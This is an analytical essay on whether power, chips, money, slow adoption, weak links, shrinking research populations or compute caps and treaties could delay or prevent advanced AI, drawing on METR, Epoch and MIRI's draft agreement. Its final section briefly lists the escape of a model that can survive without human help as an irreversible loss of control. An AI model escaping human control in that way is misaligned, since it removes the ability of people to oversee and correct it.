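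Epoch concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest constraint. The largest runs would reach roughly that size by then if they continued to grow fourfold each year, as they have been. On that trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would be 100 to 200 times the size of GPT-4's, still below the lowest figure in the table, so the constraints Epoch identified have not yet been properly tested.

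These technical limits also apply to a particular year. A power grid that is too small in 2030 can be larger in 2035. Latency is the closest to a permanent limit, because signals can't travel faster than light, but engineers can relax it somewhat by processing more examples in each training step.

Training compute is also only part of what makes AI better. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic progress. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10, and it gives the yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. If the supply of hardware stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same growth would take a little over six years.

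That calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without more hardware. They might not, because researchers need computers to test their ideas.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI doing research that produces better AI. Skeptics accept that AI can supply a huge amount of extra research labor, but expect experiments to hold back progress. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses an economic model in which the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. For example, if a tenth of the work must still go at its old speed, even infinitely fast AI can't make a project more than ten times faster.

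Two formulas show how much the strength of the bottleneck matters. Let L be research labor and C the compute available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. Under a weak bottleneck, the pace of progress is √(L × C). Under a strong bottleneck, it is 2LC/(L + C), an average in which the scarcer input counts for more. The table holds C fixed.

| Research labor multiplied by | Pace with a weak bottleneck | Pace with a strong bottleneck |
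| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Any amount | No limit | Under 2 times |

Even a strong bottleneck in compute for experiments limits only how fast AI improves, not how good it can become. Doubling that compute would double the maximum speed. Economists who expect compute to hold back AI research are therefore predicting that transformative AI will arrive later, unless something else stops progress.

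Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

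Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

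*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important but hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether technical limits could stop AI or only slow it. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, and good scores on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

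Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. (Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.) Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Cotra then assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, as in the weak-bottleneck formula, which means research labor must have increased by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

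Those reports fit the estimate surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, which is a similar number, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiment compute probably did not stay fixed, because a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more computers when they suddenly have many more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. To make algorithms improve three times as fast with no extra compute, labor would have to rise about 7.4 times. If both inputs rise together, each only has to triple. AI labor then accounts for 55% of the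 combined effect, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%.

Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives how much compute the company added. If chips were hard to get, it may have added less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Dividing the credit is partly arbitrary, because the extra computers were worth using only once AI had supplied the extra ideas. But the division matters for the future, because if experiments must grow along with labor, a shortage of chips or power would also slow AI's contribution to its own improvement.

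It is still unclear whether this feedback can sustain itself. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. With experiment compute fixed and Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, doubling the number of researchers makes research about 1.46 times as fast. The next doubling of efficiency comes sooner only if it is less than 46% harder to find. If it is harder than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress continues. More efficient algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would raise the 46% threshold.

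Experts have not settled the question. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, says some observers see today's AI-assisted research as a step toward full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but says that how much acceleration would follow is less well understood. METR's result makes it hard to argue that limited compute has prevented any speed-up so far, but it doesn't show how long the speed-up can last.

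### Which limits could be permanent?

Limits on power, chips and data slow AI's growth, but even slow growth eventually reaches any fixed target unless something caps the total. To prevent advanced AI permanently, that cap would have to be below the level of capability advanced AI requires. One example would be Chalmers's series of shrinking gains in intelligence, which never add up to more than about 21%.

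No trend in 2026 looks like that, and Epoch AI found acceleration on most of its measures. Genewein and colleagues discuss seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence, from data to deliberate slowdown, and leave open how much each one matters. Of the technical ones, the abstraction barrier looks like the best candidate for a permanent limit, if no kind of training can overcome it. Penrose's undiscovered physics could also be a permanent barrier if engineers could never reproduce it, but there is no good evidence for either possibility.

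Past barriers have failed to stop AI, which supports the view that AI progress will continue but doesn't prove it. Researchers put the most effort into obstacles they can see coming, so the predicted ones may have been the easiest to get around.

A limit on superintelligence is easier to imagine than a limit on transformative AI, because progress could stall after reaching transformative AI but before reaching superintelligence. A mathematical singularity, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date, is the least plausible of the three. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to flatten any such growth into an S-curve well before then. But Vinge's singularity requires only that progress become too fast for old models of the future to keep working.

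A barrier could also arrive too late to stop transformative AI, because existing models would probably keep getting cheaper to run even if frontier models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the underlying cost falls fourfold each year, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Millions of people could then afford AI work that only the richest companies can afford in 2026, and that alone might transform the economy.

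## How much delay could a shortage of money or slow adoption cause?

Engineers can usually get around a shortage of power or chips if somebody pays them to. But investors may stop paying, and businesses may take decades to adopt AI that already works. Most economic models of these problems imply that advanced AI comes later, though a few imply a ceiling on progress.

### If compute grows more slowly

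METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve relating an AI's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on that curve is 50%. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

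OpenAI's compute grew exponentially over much the same period, at nearly the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the time horizon if that growth slowed. They start from

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute.

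Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments use compute too:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

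If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.9. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

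This works only if γ is constant. To check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for Meta training its larger models on no more text than its smaller ones. But they inferred many of these time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and the line flattens a little at the highest levels of compute. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

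The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projection, as reported by The Information. Compute grows at about its usual rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability later, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth. If the flattening is real, one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years rather than two.

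Slower growth delays these milestones but doesn't cancel any of them. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is that time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. The table starts from a time horizon of two hours, roughly what METR measured for GPT-5 in 2025.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Wait if each takes 7 months | Wait if each takes 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
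| One work week (40 hours) | 4.3 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| One work month (167 hours) | 6.4 | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 10.0 | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |

Even if compute stopped growing, A would have no ceiling in the model. With E fixed, the second equation makes A grow in proportion to t^(1/β) in the long run, more and more slowly but without limit. A ceiling would require experimental compute to shrink fast enough that the integral of E^λ over the whole future stayed finite. This is the same condition that separates delay from prevention for the accumulated hazard.

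All of this assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute and not on the number of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same computers. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, so human researchers make little difference. AI researchers might make more difference, because with the same coefficients, research labor that grew tenfold a year would nearly double the time horizon every year even if compute didn't grow.

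### Time horizons measured in 2026

So far, time horizons have grown faster than either version of the forecast. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR released another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If they had kept doubling every seven months, as in the old trend, AI would have reached one-week tasks in about 2028, and the slowdown in compute would have added two years.

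This doesn't refute the slowdown forecast, because OpenAI's projected slowdown hasn't started. But it casts doubt on the assumption about researchers, especially since METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI's help with research. Another explanation is that companies moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted for that reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

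A funding shortage would also have less progress left to delay. If the time horizon is one work week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one work month around the middle of 2027. If the growth rate halved immediately, the horizon would reach one work month in early 2028, about seven months later. Even if the horizon doubled only every 14 months, it would get there in the spring of 2029.

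These measurements are rough. Cotra's 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their completion times are also estimates.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with data on ordinary work tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the real time horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google, a gap of a little over five doublings. If the real time horizon grows as fast as METR's, it trails by about a year and a half at the recent pace, or three years at the older, slower one. But Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real time horizon grew much more slowly than forecast, which would mean the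 lag is getting longer.

### When the money runs out

AI research has lost funding twice, in periods called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had failed to deliver what its supporters had promised, and the government then stopped funding most university research on it. DARPA also cut its AI funding in the United States around the same time. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and on specialized computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and Japan ended a large national project in the early 1990s without reaching its most ambitious goals.

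The winters closed companies and drove students into other fields. The researchers who stayed kept working, though some stopped calling their work AI. Researchers popularized the standard method of training neural networks in 1986 and had trained networks to read handwritten digits by 1989. In 1997, after the second winter, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

Hardware also kept improving during the AI winters, because businesses, scientists and home computer buyers were paying for it. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, it grows more than 3,000-fold in twenty years. The neural networks that revived the field in 2012 depended on graphics chips that manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. So the winters probably delayed new ideas in AI by some years but had very little effect on the computing power available, and more funding in 1975 could not have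 bought the computers of 2012.

A collapse today would do more damage, because AI companies are now among the chipmakers' largest customers. The table uses Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors (1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) to show what happens to effective compute if spending stays flat. In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts.

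| | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a thousandfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending keeps growing | 11 times | 2.9 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms keep their pace | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms slow too | 2.1 times | 9.3 years |

A large enough drop in spending would add to these waits. If developers had to cut training compute by 80%, making up the loss would take at least another two years at the slowest of these rates, and longer if chip progress slowed for lack of customers. But chips already running would survive a crash, and bankrupt owners tend to sell them cheaply. Investment also recovered after both AI winters, which is evidence against some writers' claim that a deliberate pause would end it for good.

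Investors had a scare in the autumn of 2026. According to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6% after its quarterly results in late October, their largest one-day loss since the company went public. Amazon's fell nearly 7% at one point in after-hours trading, and Meta's also fell after its results.

Actual investment had barely changed by the end of October. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. The companies announced these plans with the results that upset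 investors, and they order data centers long before paying for them, so a change of mind would take some time to show up in the figures.

The companies used to pay for their data centers out of profits, with plenty left over. But 王 reports that in the third quarter Amazon spent $33.5 billion more cash than it took in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, though Microsoft still had $18.6 billion to spare. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest builders as a group to run short of cash in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) notes that some of Microsoft's rivals are relying more on capital markets as a result.

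If those markets closed and the three companies with a shortfall cut investment until they broke even, the four companies' quarterly total would drop by about $45 billion, to $165 billion. That would still be about 45% more than a year earlier. A panic among lenders would therefore slow the growth of these companies' spending without reversing it, as long as their other businesses stayed healthy. Companies with less income of their own are more exposed. Oracle has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing before its 2030 financial year and expects to invest less in 2029, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*. Its shares rose by more than 13% on the news.

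A real collapse would probably happen only if customers left too, and they haven't. Cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google over the year. Some of that revenue comes from AI companies spending their investors' money, so part of it would disappear in a crash.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, whether or not investors stay patient. By "normal" they mean that AI is like earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

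Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people learn to use the products and organizations restructure around them. A better model speeds up only the progress in methods. When factory owners began to electrify, many replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because institutions there demand evidence of safety and somebody to hold responsible.

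Suppose AI could already do half the work in an economy, and each year 5% of the businesses that don't yet use it adopt it. Half of the businesses that started without AI would have adopted it after 14 years, and 90% after 45. If only 2% adopted it each year, this would take 34 and 114 years. Adoption would still approach 100% at either rate. It would level off below that only if some businesses never adopted AI and never lost their customers to competitors that did.

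Slow adoption delays transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. It delays superintelligence much less, because AI companies adopt their own products immediately and could automate their own research while other organizations, such as hospitals, were still deciding how to use chatbots. AI companies need the rest of the economy mainly for revenue. If sales grew too slowly to justify the investment, slow adoption would lead to a shortage of money.

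### Weak links

Even fast adoption might not transform the economy quickly if some tasks are hard to automate. A hospital that automates diagnosis but still needs nurses to lift patients can treat only as many patients as the nurses can lift. The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones, whose model of research Whitfill and colleagues borrowed, calls such tasks weak links.

The idea depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If it is below one, plentiful diagnosis is a poor replacement for scarce nursing. As automated tasks become cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that are still slow, which set the overall pace. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes several models with this result. In one by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, AI that generates ideas could in principle cause a growth singularity, but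 sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that weak links slow growth even when AI can automate both production and research.

In an extreme case, every product needs an equal amount of every task, automated tasks cost nothing, and all workers move to the tasks that remain. Output is then inversely proportional to the share of tasks people still do. Suppose AI has automated half of all tasks and takes over another percentage point each year.

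| Years from now | Tasks people still do | Output, compared with no automation | Growth in the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 2 times | 2% |
| 25 | 25% | 4 times | 4% |
| 40 | 10% | 10 times | 11% |
| 48 | 2% | 50 times | 100% |

For decades, growth looks ordinary. Then it explodes, because each of the last tasks to be automated makes up a larger share of the remaining bottleneck. If AI can eventually do every task, the tasks it can't yet do only delay the explosion. If AI can never do the last 10% of tasks, output can rise only tenfold, apart from ordinary improvements in how people do those tasks. That limit would rule out a singularity in economic growth but not transformative AI, since a tenfold rise in output is comparable to the growth in average income since the industrial revolution.

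The main dispute is over whether some tasks can never be automated. People may choose to reserve some tasks for humans. If voters always insist on human judges, trials will never go faster than those judges can work, but that limits the supply of trials, not the ability of machines. Other tasks are just difficult to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, so it looks more like a temporary weak link than a permanent one.

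The speed of automation also matters. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026), whose model contrasts with Jones's, finds that a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, calls slow automation one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, but judges it unlikely to prevent such growth. Some of the review's scenarios assume that full automation eventually raises output a hundredfold. Spread evenly, that increase would mean growth of 58% a year over ten years, but less than 5% a year over a century.

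The acceleration in growth would spread over a century only if AI that can do everything needed vastly more compute and data than AI that starts to speed up growth. If it needed a million times as much effective compute, developers would close that gap in about six years at the recent elevenfold yearly growth. If spending stayed flat and algorithmic progress also slowed, they would need almost nineteen years. Weak links would therefore cause their longest delays if money were also short. Both estimates assume that enough compute can automate every task.

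### A shrinking supply of researchers

Among economic arguments, the one based on falling populations comes closest to implying prevention rather than delay. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones modeled a population that shrinks indefinitely because birth rates stay low. Fewer people means fewer researchers, and in the model living standards level off while the population gradually disappears.

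If the number of researchers keeps falling by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 1/0.01, or 100 years of work at the present level. Technologies that need more than that never arrive, even though research never quite stops. This would be an exception to Bostrom's conjecture, if a world with only a handful of scientists left still counts as one where research continues.

Whether population decline would prevent advanced AI depends on how much research remains. Suppose the yearly chance of developing it is 5% today and falls by 1% a year along with the number of researchers. The accumulated hazard, or sum of the yearly chances, is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the chance that advanced AI ever arrives is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. If the yearly chance starts at 0.5%, the accumulated hazard is only 0.5 and the chance is 39%. Population decline could therefore prevent a technology that is centuries away,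 but would hardly affect one that is close, because a 1% annual decline would remove only about two years' worth of research over the next twenty years.

The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, and the number of researchers can grow for longer if more people choose research as a career. AI could also offset a slow decline in the number of researchers by doing enough of their work, even if it didn't match the best scientists. Jones's ceiling would therefore apply only if AI stalled well short of human ability for most of a century and then stayed there.

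Robin Hanson also expects falling populations to nearly halt innovation if advanced AI doesn't come first, but he thinks the halt will be temporary. Small religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing while most of the world moves toward population decline. Hanson expects their descendants to become the majority eventually, after which the population will grow again and innovation will resume. He expects this to take centuries. The delay could last much longer if those descendants also inherit the Amish wariness of new technology.

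## How long could a binding limit or ban hold AI back?

Shortages of money, customers or researchers would slow AI without anyone intending it. Governments that wanted to slow AI would probably start by limiting training compute, because large groups of AI chips are expensive and hard to hide, and the chips come from very few factories.

### Caps on training compute

A compute cap bans training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explains that the threshold can limit either the total number of operations or the speed at which a group of chips performs them. Inspectors then have to check what all the computing power above the threshold is used for.

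A fixed cap on training operations weakens as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute still grows a thousandfold in 6.3 years (ln 1,000 / ln 3). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that threefold estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues give a newer estimate of about sixfold, which shortens that time to 3.9 years. They checked their results by looking for models that matched earlier models' capabilities with less training compute.

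Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a cap of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week.

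Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today, a figure invented for illustration. Better algorithms could quickly bring such a model under the cap, and then within reach of a small company.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 10²² are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

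With Whitfill and colleagues' coefficient of 0.45, a thousandfold gain in effective compute lengthens the tasks AI can complete by only about 22-fold, from one work week to a little over five months. That is still a lot of progress to make without anyone breaking the cap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent capability gains. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

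The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button". A panel of experts would revise the cap regularly, and could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. Manufacturers would build limits into the chips, so that a chip might stop working without a valid license. Authorities would also trace chips from the factory to the buyer and restrict production and exports.

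But a lower cap also requires inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips today, 100 chips will be enough in about four years if algorithms improve threefold each year, and in less than three years if they improve sixfold. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their pause as temporary, and it would probably have to be, since their plan controls hardware but not research.

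### Would a freeze slow research too?

These waits assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace while compute stands still. A freeze that also covered experiments would slow the algorithms down. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the size of that effect depends on β, which measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute stays fixed and algorithms start out improving threefold a year, the model implies

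A^β = 1 + 1.1 × β × t,

where A is the total improvement in algorithms after t years and 1.1 is ln 3. A thousandfold improvement then takes about 14 years if β is 0.2, 56 years if β is 0.5, and 900 years if β is 1. The estimate of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues cite is for the ratio λ/β, so it doesn't settle which of these waits is most realistic.

A cap on training runs would not stop experiments, however, because many of them are small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations and calculates what share of them researchers could have developed under various caps, such as one limiting each developer to five H100s. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

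That calculation may understate the effect of a cap. It gives every innovation the same weight, but an idea that works on five chips may fail on 50,000, and nobody would discover this under a strict limit. But a cap on training doesn't stop anyone from running existing models, which already do some of the research. A freeze on hardware could therefore delay AI by anything from a few years to several decades, and the length of the delay would be hard to predict.

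### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on that guess, so their agreement restricts research as well as hardware. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for it. First, at threefold progress a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. Second, progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, somebody might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

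The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would then bring in as many other countries as possible.

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Retraining an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and only listed methods are allowed |
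| Training with less than 10²² | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |
| Research on general training methods or better AI chips | Controlled or banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The cap is below the amount of computation some developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models were above the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The agreement also allows exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

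Inspectors would visit data centers, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Tracking new chips looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Checking research is harder, but fairly few people do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of their jobs, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If a country built superintelligence anyway, others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centers.

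One weakness is that surprise inspections require the agreement of every member of the governing council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country would also run its own intelligence effort, which might reveal cheating but could not make the other admit inspectors.

The research restrictions would greatly lengthen the delay if they worked. If they slowed algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 10% a year, a thousandfold gain would take 72 years instead of 6.3. If the 10% rate itself then shrank by a twentieth each year, as researchers retired and skills faded, algorithms would improve only about sevenfold in total. The cap could then hold indefinitely, as long as regulators had set it at less than a seventh of the danger level and no unexpected method got around it.

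The draft agreement relies on an assumption that was safer in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by being used. They warned that if a model could do a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. In late 2026, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. By that reasoning, an agreement signed today would probably need to be stricter than the draft.

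### A ban without an end date

The word "premature" in the MIRI agreement's title suggests a delay, and Scher and colleagues write that the halt might last for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, want a ban with no fixed end. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue only that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built with anything like current techniques and understanding. So they appear to expect superintelligence eventually, once people know how to build it safely.

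The agreement has "unlimited duration", but it describes what might justify lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Experts would also have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls against misuse.

The ban could therefore end because it succeeded or because it broke down. If each year there were a 2% chance of meeting the conditions for lifting it and a 1% chance of a breakdown, the ban would have a median length of 23 years and a two-thirds chance of ending as intended. It would be certain to end eventually, and either ending would make superintelligence possible again. The ban could prevent superintelligence permanently only if both yearly chances shrank quickly enough.

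Treaties can end even if they have no end date. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most intermediate-range nuclear missile systems in 1987, with no time limit, and the United States withdrew in 2019. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips, and others could still attack its data centers if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms discourage leaving, but the threat of attack works only as long as other countries are willing to carry it out.

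Under a stronger agreement than the one Scher and colleagues proposed, governments would destroy existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that changed its mind might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI safely. This makes their agreement easier to accept, but a country that broke it could resume AI development sooner.

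### When it becomes too late to start

How long a ban could last also depends on when it begins. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need much less compute, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the escape of one that can survive without human help. Another six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. Governments could still fix the other four, which are political or technical failures such as a refusal to accept foreign inspectors.

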